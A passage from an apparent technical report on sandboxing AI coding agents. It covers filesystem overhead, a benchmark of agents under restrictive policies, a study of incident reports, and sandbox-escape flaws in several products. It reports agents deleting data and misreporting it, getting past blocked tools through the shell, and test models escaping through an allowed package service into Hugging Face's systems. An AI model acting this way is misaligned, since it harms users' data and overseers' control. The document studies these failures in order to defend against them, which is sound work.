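Hempel and colleagues measured the delay added by Kairos, which stages files on the host and shares them with a microVM through FUSE. Each cycle of their file test created a 4 KB file, wrote to it, flushed it to disk, read it and deleted it. Over three rounds of 200 cycles, Kairos added an average of 9.62 milliseconds per cycle, or about 1.9 milliseconds per operation. Its proxy added an average of 1.15 milliseconds per request over 50 allowed requests.

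Hempel and colleagues call these delays negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. This is true when the agent touches only a few files at a time. Ten file operations add 19 milliseconds, while Wang and Zheng put the time for a model call at 0.1 to 10 seconds.

A build is different. Suppose it performs 50,000 file operations, one after another:

50,000 × 1.9 milliseconds = 95 seconds

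A build that normally takes 20 seconds would then take almost two minutes. Few users would notice the delay in an hour-long session with one such build, but it would add up to about 16 minutes if the agent rebuilt the project after each of ten changes.

This sum probably overstates the delay in a real build. The 1.9-millisecond average includes forcing data onto the disk, which is usually slow and which compilers seldom do. Builds also work on several files at once, so delays can overlap. Vangoor and colleagues measured FUSE's share of a write at 27.4 microseconds, and at that rate 50,000 requests would add only 1.4 seconds. Most of the delay in Kairos therefore probably comes from the microVM, the staging and the disk.

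Kairos also costs more to run because it uses a model to judge deferred effects. On *AgentDojo*, this raised token use by 17.7% without attacks and by 33.6% under attack.

Users can measure how much FUSE slows their build by timing it inside and outside the mount. If the difference is large, they can keep installed packages and build output on the container's own disk and send only the source files through FUSE. The `shop` configuration already does this for packages. This setup avoids creating many small files through FUSE, but no experiment has measured how much time it saves. The file rules and staging no longer cover the build output, so none of it should go back to the host.

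### Boundary-Bench: twelve agents under three policies

A slow filesystem costs time, but a rule that blocks a necessary step can cost the whole task. Davidovich and colleagues measured this in August 2026 with Boundary-Bench. They ran 12 pairs of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work such as compiling software and setting up servers. Each pair attempted every task three times under each of three policies, which gave 9,612 runs:

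- Under the control policy, the agent was root, had unrestricted internet access and could write anywhere.
- Under the non-root policy, it had an ordinary user account with no way to become root.
- The strictest policy also removed the account's remaining special privileges, limited web access to 205 domains and made most of the filesystem read-only. The agent could still write to its working directories, temporary directories and the harness's own folders.

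The 205 domains were a general list for developers, and the researchers did not adjust it to the tasks. They also did not tell the agents about the rules, so an agent learned of a restriction only when an action failed with an ordinary error.

The costs below are in US dollars for one attempt at all 89 tasks.

| Model and harness | Success, control | Success, non-root | Success, strictest | Cost, control | Cost, strictest |
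|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 45.59 | 58.88 (+29%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | 24.60 | 30.27 (+23%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 13.28 | 15.41 (+16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 113.89 | 138.21 (+21%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 123.44 | 164.23 (+33%) |
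| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 316.44 | 375.30 (+19%) |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 215.26 | 290.11 (+35%) |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 24.93 | 36.62 (+47%) |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 30.12 | 39.40 (+31%) |
| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | 19.82 | 26.63 (+34%) |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 19.34 | 26.26 (+36%) |
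| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 46.20 | 123.49 (+167%) |

Under the strictest policy, every pair completed fewer tasks and cost more. Success rates fell by 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) to 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5). Costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%, and Grok 4.5 had by far the largest increase. Small differences between pairs are unreliable because each pair attempted each task only three times.

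Most of the drop in success came from removing root access. Averaged over the 12 pairs, success fell by 12.3 points from the control to the non-root policy and by another 2.0 points under the strictest policy. Four pairs did slightly better under the strictest policy than under the non-root policy, probably by chance.

Those 2.0 points do not show whether file rules or network rules had the larger effect, because the last step changed both at once, along with the remaining privileges. The effects also overlap, since an ordinary user already cannot write to system directories, so making them read-only changes little. To separate the effects, researchers would have to add the file rules and the network rules to the non-root policy one at a time. Even then, the file-rule results would apply only to read-only mounts, because a FUSE policy that hides secrets and stages changes to a project would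 interfere with different tasks.

If the agent completes fewer tasks mainly because it lacks root access, a microVM in which it can be root, as in Docker Sandboxes, might recover much of that loss. Davidovich and colleagues did not test such a setup.

### Impossible tasks and flawed checks

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. Six required the agent to put files in a protected location, for example by installing a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh needed a file from Hugging Face, which was not on the allowlist. Davidovich and colleagues confirmed that each of the other 82 tasks had a permitted solution. The benchmark's own solution worked for 50, and they wrote new ones for the remaining 32. On these 82 tasks, the success rate fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

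Agents nonetheless passed the Hugging Face task 13 times. The task was to find the number of tokens in a dataset, and the agents submitted the exact figure, perhaps because it had appeared in their training data. The benchmark's verifier, the program that determines whether a task is complete, checked only the number.

Five other verifiers were too strict because they checked for software only where root would normally install it. They could reject working software in a directory the agent was allowed to use. In one task, the agent had to build the database program SQLite. None of the 36 runs passed under the strictest policy, but 80.6% passed after the researchers made the verifier check the project directory too. A similar fix raised another task's pass rate from 0% to 19.4%.

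The other three repairs changed nothing. In one of these tasks, agents had to install a statistics package and use it to estimate some values. Their estimates were correct in nearly every run, but each agent had installed the package where only its own script could find it. The verifier opened a new session, could not load the package and failed the run. The misplaced installation was a real defect, though agents without restrictions passed 88.9% of the time.

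The success rates in the table come from the original verifiers, so they slightly overstate the losses. With the repaired verifiers, average success on the 82 solvable tasks fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

### How the additional failures happened

On the solvable tasks, timeouts rose from 12.0% of runs under the control policy to 16.4% under the strictest, and wrong solutions rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Agents rarely gave up early under either policy (2.4% and 2.7% of runs). Successful runs under restrictions used 26% more tokens and took 13% longer than comparable runs without them.

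To see where the extra cost came from, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks 100 times each, with and without the strictest policy. Under the policy, its success rate stayed at about 84% at compiling the C compiler CompCert, but fell from 90% to 29% on a task that involved training an image classifier. The median cost roughly tripled on both. In nearly all cases, the extra cost came from the agent working around a blocked step by compiling its tools from source or finding the data elsewhere.

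Such workarounds can also make a policy less safe than it looks. An agent that cannot reach a package's official source may install an unofficial copy from an allowed host such as GitHub.

About a third of the runs with complete logs hit at least one restriction. Runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 blocks, and one run retried a blocked destination 86 times. Package installers, which retry automatically, caused some of these blocks. The researchers found no repeated attempts after errors about a read-only filesystem or missing privileges.

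### Writing rules that cost less

Before starting an agent, a user can find many of the restrictions that would reduce its task success. In Boundary-Bench, the 32 tasks whose published solution broke under the strictest policy accounted for 83.5% of the additional failures. Average success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose solution still worked, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a drop that chance could explain.

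Most real projects have no published solution, but running their install, build and test commands under the policy should reveal many of the same problems. Davidovich and colleagues tested the method only on benchmark tasks, though.

The remaining advice is inference from these results, since no experiment compared a policy with and without it.

Dependencies should be available in advance, either in the container image or on a mirror the agent can reach. This removes the main reason for the workarounds that tripled the cost of the two tasks. The agent also needs a writable directory for extra packages. The container's settings should make every new process search that directory, or the agent may repeat the mistake with the statistics package.

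Error messages should make clear that a refusal is final. Boundary-Bench's proxy returned only the code 403, which can also mean that a website has a temporary problem or requires a login. A better message would state that the policy blocks the host and that retrying will not help, and would name a mirror to use instead. Kairos notifies the agent of each refusal, but Hempel and colleagues did not test the effect of these notices separately. Many programs show only the error code when a proxy refuses a connection, so the agent's instructions should also list the permitted hosts.

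Time and spending limits should be set using trial runs under the actual policy. Limits based on unrestricted runs will stop some agents that would have finished, and repeated such failures may lead users to turn the protection off.

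## Reports from real use: damage and flaws

Some users have switched protection off because it got in their way, and public bug reports describe what happened to a few of them. Zhong and colleagues based the design of YoloFS on a study of 290 reports of agents misusing files. Other researchers have found flaws in the sandboxes, including four from 2026.

### Where the 290 reports came from

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. GitHub issues account for 205 of them, social media posts for 31, product forums for 25 and blog posts for 18. The other 11 come from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. Claude Code appears in 97 reports, Codex in 61, Cursor in 37, Gemini in 32 and Copilot in 28. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

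They sorted the reports into three groups:

- 158 incidents, in which an agent did confirmed harm
- 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack
- 83 weaknesses, in which someone described a flaw but showed no harm from it

The researchers read 100 reports themselves to define labels for causes and consequences. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They do not report how often the agent agreed with them, so small differences between categories mean little.

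### What the agents damaged

The figures on consequences cover only the 207 incidents and exploits. Many reports omit some details, and Zhong and colleagues calculated each percentage from the reports that included the relevant detail.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote over or corrupted data 44%, deleted data 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Did the harm reach beyond the project? | Yes in 42%: system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% |
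| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, admitted the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Could the user recover? | No 40%, easily 31%, with substantial effort 29% |

Of the 40% that users could not recover from, 23 percentage points were total losses and 17 were partial losses, such as work not yet committed to git.

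One agent destroyed 110 legal documents that a user kept in iCloud, Apple's online storage. The computer held only empty placeholders for the files, and the agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. A reviewer who checked only the file names would have seen 110 files in their new location and might have accepted the change.

The location figures show roughly how much a container would have helped. In the 42% of cases where the harm reached outside the project, a container that mounts only the project would have put most of the targets out of reach. It would also interfere with package managers, which write to shared directories, and with the many programs that read the user's configuration. In the other 58%, the harm stayed inside the project, where the agent has to be able to write. A container with a writable mount doesn't prevent that harm, so the user needs staging,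 snapshots or a backup.

Writes and deletions make up 83% of the cases, and staging can reverse both until someone accepts the changes. The remaining 17% need rules on file reads and network access. This matching of cases to controls is an inference, since nobody has replayed the incidents inside a confined environment.

One agent erased a file and immediately afterward reported that no problems had occurred. Reactions like this are a good reason to record changes outside the agent.

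Zhong and colleagues also labelled the causes in all 290 reports, often finding more than one per report. The model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and the user's review to 105. The model's most common fault was an action that did not match what the user wanted (130 reports). Prompt injection appears in only 21 reports, so most of the reported problems arose without an attack on the agent.

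In 77 reports, the agent used the shell to do something that the harness had blocked in its built-in tools. For example, an agent that could not open a file with the file reader printed it with a shell command.

### Sandboxes that users switched off

Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of what they call sandbox misfit. The term covers two opposite faults, for which they give no separate counts. Some sandboxes were too strict and blocked test suites, builds or GPU access. Others ran as intended but left valuable files exposed, so agents deleted a writable project or leaked credentials that the sandbox shared with them.

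A sandbox that is too strict can end up giving no protection. In the versions that Zhong and colleagues examined, Codex and Cursor enabled a sandbox by default but offered to rerun failed commands outside it. After enough of these prompts, some users disabled the sandbox entirely. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Visual Studio Code's Copilot left theirs off by default, and OpenCode had none.

In one report, Claude Code's sandbox kept blocking `git push` over SSH even though the user had exempted the command, so the user had to turn the sandbox off to push. In another, an agent with its sandbox disabled ran a deletion from the wrong directory and destroyed the repository's history, including at least 76 unpushed commits. The sandbox might not have saved them, because coding agents usually have write access to the repository they work in.

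Users tire of approval prompts in the same way. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make a decision. One user approved the deletion of configuration files several times without reading the prompts. Another turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

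According to one report, once a user had approved all shell commands in advance, Claude Code could run a command outside its sandbox without asking.

A container that the user starts around the whole harness avoids this last problem, because neither the agent nor the harness can rerun a command outside it. But the user has to stop the session and change the settings to give the agent more access, and someone who has had to restart three times in a morning may mount the whole home directory instead. A FUSE policy that accepts narrow exceptions while the agent runs gives people less reason to do that, particularly if the exceptions expire when the session ends.

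NVIDIA recommends tightly scoped network allowlists partly because they reduce approval requests, and therefore approval fatigue. This works only if the allowlist contains what the task needs; otherwise the agent keeps running into refusals, as it did in the Boundary-Bench experiments. NVIDIA also recommends company-wide lists of forbidden destinations that individual users cannot override.

Zhong and colleagues go further and conclude that fixed policies written in advance do not suit agents, because nobody can fully predict which files a task will need. They count rigid policies as a cause in 130 reports. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of those policies were defaults meant to suit every user and task, and someone writing a policy for one known job has much less to predict. The researchers also chose the categories while developing a system whose main selling point is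 that its rules can change during a run.

### What public reports cannot show

Public reports do not give rates. Claude Code has 97 reports and Cursor has 37, but Claude Code may have had more users or a busier public issue tracker, so the difference does not show that it is more dangerous. The reports also cannot show how much switching off a sandbox raises the risk, because nobody has published how many sessions ended well with and without one.

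Public reports include many failures of protection but almost no accidents that protection prevented. If a container hides the home directory and an agent tries to delete it, the command fails and the user sees at most an error message, which few people report on GitHub. The reports therefore can't show how often protection works.

The sample also depends on what people notice. Users notice a lost project at once but may never discover that a key was stolen. All the cases in which the affected user remained unaware came from security researchers, and they typically involved secrets sent out silently. The true share of leaks may therefore be higher than 17%. On the other hand, 49 of the 207 cases are demonstrations, and some of these show leaks that never happened to a real user. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

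Case reports are much better evidence that a particular route exists, because one well-documented case is enough to show it. Such a case often also shows which control failed.

### Files that trusted programs run

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe seven flaws that their company, Pillar Security, found in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's coding environment, Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or obeyed it, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox itself.

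| Weakness | Affected products | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sandbox profile that allows whatever it does not forbid | Antigravity | Code runs outside the sandbox through a system feature that the profile's author overlooked | Refuse by default and list what the agent may do |
| Project files that act as code | Cursor, Antigravity | An editor or extension on the host runs the agent's code | Protect or stage these files, and run such helpers inside the sandbox |
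| A command filter that trusts a program's name | Codex | A command that looks read-only has other effects | Check the whole command and restrict what it can do |
| A privileged service on the host within the agent's reach | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The service does work that the agent may not do itself | Keep the service's socket out of the sandbox |

Four of the seven flaws belong in the second row. In these, the agent's process stayed isolated, but the file rules failed because they treated the whole project as harmless data. Network rules on the agent would not have helped, since they do not apply to programs the host runs.

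A FUSE rule against changing hooks, editor tasks and agent settings would have blocked some of these routes, but not all. In one of the Cursor flaws, the sandbox's path rules missed Git metadata because it was in a directory not called `.git`. The `.git` rules in the `shop` configuration have the same gap.

Staging removes most of this risk, because programs on the host keep reading the original project until the user accepts the changes, whatever the new files are called. The user should review the changes as plain text, because opening the staged copy in an editor that runs project settings automatically could execute the agent's changes before the user has accepted them.

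A better container setting fixes the problem in the last row. Exposing the Docker control socket was already the worst of the listed container mistakes, and Pillar found that sandboxes built into coding agents can expose it too.

Docker Sandboxes had the same kind of flaw, CVE-2026-121614, which stack.watch's list of published vulnerabilities, *Docker Sandboxes*, dates to 3 November 2026. Docker's tool ran some git commands on the host that used settings from the repository. A sandbox with a writable direct mount could change those settings and have code run on the host, outside the microVM, with the user's permissions. In clone mode, the read-only mount kept the sandbox from altering the host's repository. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.50.0.

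#### The dispute over severity

Cursor fixed the flaws specific to its product, two of them in version 3.0.0. One of those two is listed in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2026-48124. OpenAI fixed the command filter in Codex 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug.

Google accepted both Antigravity flaws as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit, because an attacker must first trick a developer, for example into trusting a malicious repository. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google patched neither. Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk of using coding agents.

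The vendors also disagreed about the privileged service. Cohen and colleagues list this flaw as fixed, with the advisory GHSA-v4xv-rqh3-w9mc, but Pillar Security writes elsewhere that one vendor paid for the report yet classed it as informational and declined to request a CVE entry. That vendor argued that its sandbox blocks such sockets unless the user explicitly allows them. The Gemini CLI team did not consider it a bug, because its documentation describes the risk.

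The argument about the socket is reasonable where the dangerous access is off by default. Google's argument is weaker, because developers open unfamiliar repositories all the time, often to find out whether they can trust them, and a sandbox is supposed to make that safe. Pillar has a commercial interest here, since it sells a product that monitors what trusted programs do with an agent's files.

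### An allowed package service

OpenAI (2026) reports that in July 2026, models it was testing reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal package service, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The package service was the only service the models' network rules allowed them to use.

The ban on direct internet access held, but the service behind the allowlist failed, and it could reach much more than the agents could. Narrower network rules on both sides of the service probably would have helped, while file rules would have made no difference to this route. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends giving clients only the functions they need to download packages and allowing the service to connect only to the registries it serves.

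The second of these is more valuable because it still works when nobody yet knows about the flaw. Installing updates promptly could not have fixed this flaw, since no update existed. For the same reason, GitLab advises treating any internal service that an untrusted program can reach as if it were exposed to the open internet.

GitLab also suggests monitoring a package service's traffic. This traffic is very regular, with short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed, so long connections, large outgoing transfers and calls to administrative functions stand out.

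Nobody seems to dispute that this case was severe. OpenAI called it unprecedented and said it had introduced stricter controls on its infrastructure, accepting that this would slow research.

### Vercel's network filter

Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports a flaw that the security start-up AIR found in Vercel Sandbox. An agent could get an approved server to pass data to a server that is not on the allowlist by exploiting how the approved server checks digital certificates. The sandbox never contacts that other server directly, so its traffic looks normal.

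The network layer failed here. AIR's finding does not involve a break in the process's isolation, and tighter container settings would not have stopped the leak. A FUSE rule would have limited the damage by keeping the agent from reading secrets it could then send out.

A narrower allowlist also helps, because every server on it is a possible relay. But users can hardly know how each server handles certificates. Cutting off the network before the agent receives private data is more reliable when the task allows it.

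A proxy that terminates TLS might also block the route, because the proxy would open its own connection to the approved server and would not pass on the agent's certificate. This is an inference from how such proxies work, and it assumes that the proxy does not make the same kind of outside request when it checks a certificate.

AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called the leak very hard to patch. Hoffman said Vercel had asked for time in October because it was not yet clear how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so the public assessment of severity comes mainly from AIR, which found the flaw. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

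### Docker's credential proxy

Another flaw affected the proxy that supplies API keys to Docker Sandboxes. Endor Labs, the security company that found the flaw, reports in *CVE-2026-136998* that a third-party configuration kit the user had approved once could make the proxy send a real key to an attacker.

When a user approved a kit, Docker recorded the domains allowed to receive the key. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) explains that Docker did not check those domains again on later runs. A malicious update to the kit could therefore name a new destination for the key without a new prompt to the user. The logs did not show that the proxy had added a key to the request. The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. It first appeared in version 0.43.0, and Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026.

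The credential proxy failed but, as PCQuest points out, the microVM did not. A FUSE rule would not have helped, because the key was never in a file the agent could open, and neither would changing the container's settings.

A network rule outside the kit's control would probably have prevented this by refusing the connection to the new destination. Kits can bring their own network rules, so the user or the organisation has to set this rule. The `shop` configuration avoids the problem because its proxy ties each key to a fixed host.

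Users should install version 0.55.0 or later, review the approvals they have given to third-party kits, and replace any key that may have leaked. A spending limit on each key reduces the loss from a similar incident. Docker (2026) had already closed a related gap in version 0.51.0, released on 3 November. From that version on, the proxy inserted a custom secret only if the user had named the hosts that may receive it.

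*Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Endor Labs rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10. PCQuest adds that the researchers demonstrated it with a test key and that their findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. This is consistent with the rating because the rating describes what an attacker could do, and an attacker first needed control of a kit that people had already approved.

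### Earlier flaws in Docker Sandboxes

The product had other flaws besides the credential one. By mid-November 2026, stack.watch had listed 12 vulnerabilities for it that year, with an average score of 6.6 out of 10.

In four of them, a trusted program followed a link out of the directory where it was supposed to stay. The most severe, with a score of 9.4, was in the VirtioFS file server on macOS. This flaw could let a malicious guest read and change any file on the host that the server's user could access.

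Three of the reported flaws concerned the network. One let a sandbox send data out through DNS despite its allowlist. The start-up script for `shop` would have detected this, because it checks that looking up an outside name fails. Another removed the block on ICMP when the Docker daemon restarted. The script doesn't test ICMP, and even with such a test, it would have to run again after each daemon restart to catch this kind of flaw.

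A correct setting can also fail. *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw that let a sandbox write to host directories by another path even though the user had mounted them read-only. A write test at the expected path would have been blocked, making the directories seem protected. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity.

The twelve published flaws in Docker Sandboxes show that an agent can also attack the programs that enforce the rules. The same is true of a FUSE daemon that someone has written for their own project, which far fewer people will have examined. A product with no published flaws is not necessarily safer, since it may be that nobody has looked for them.
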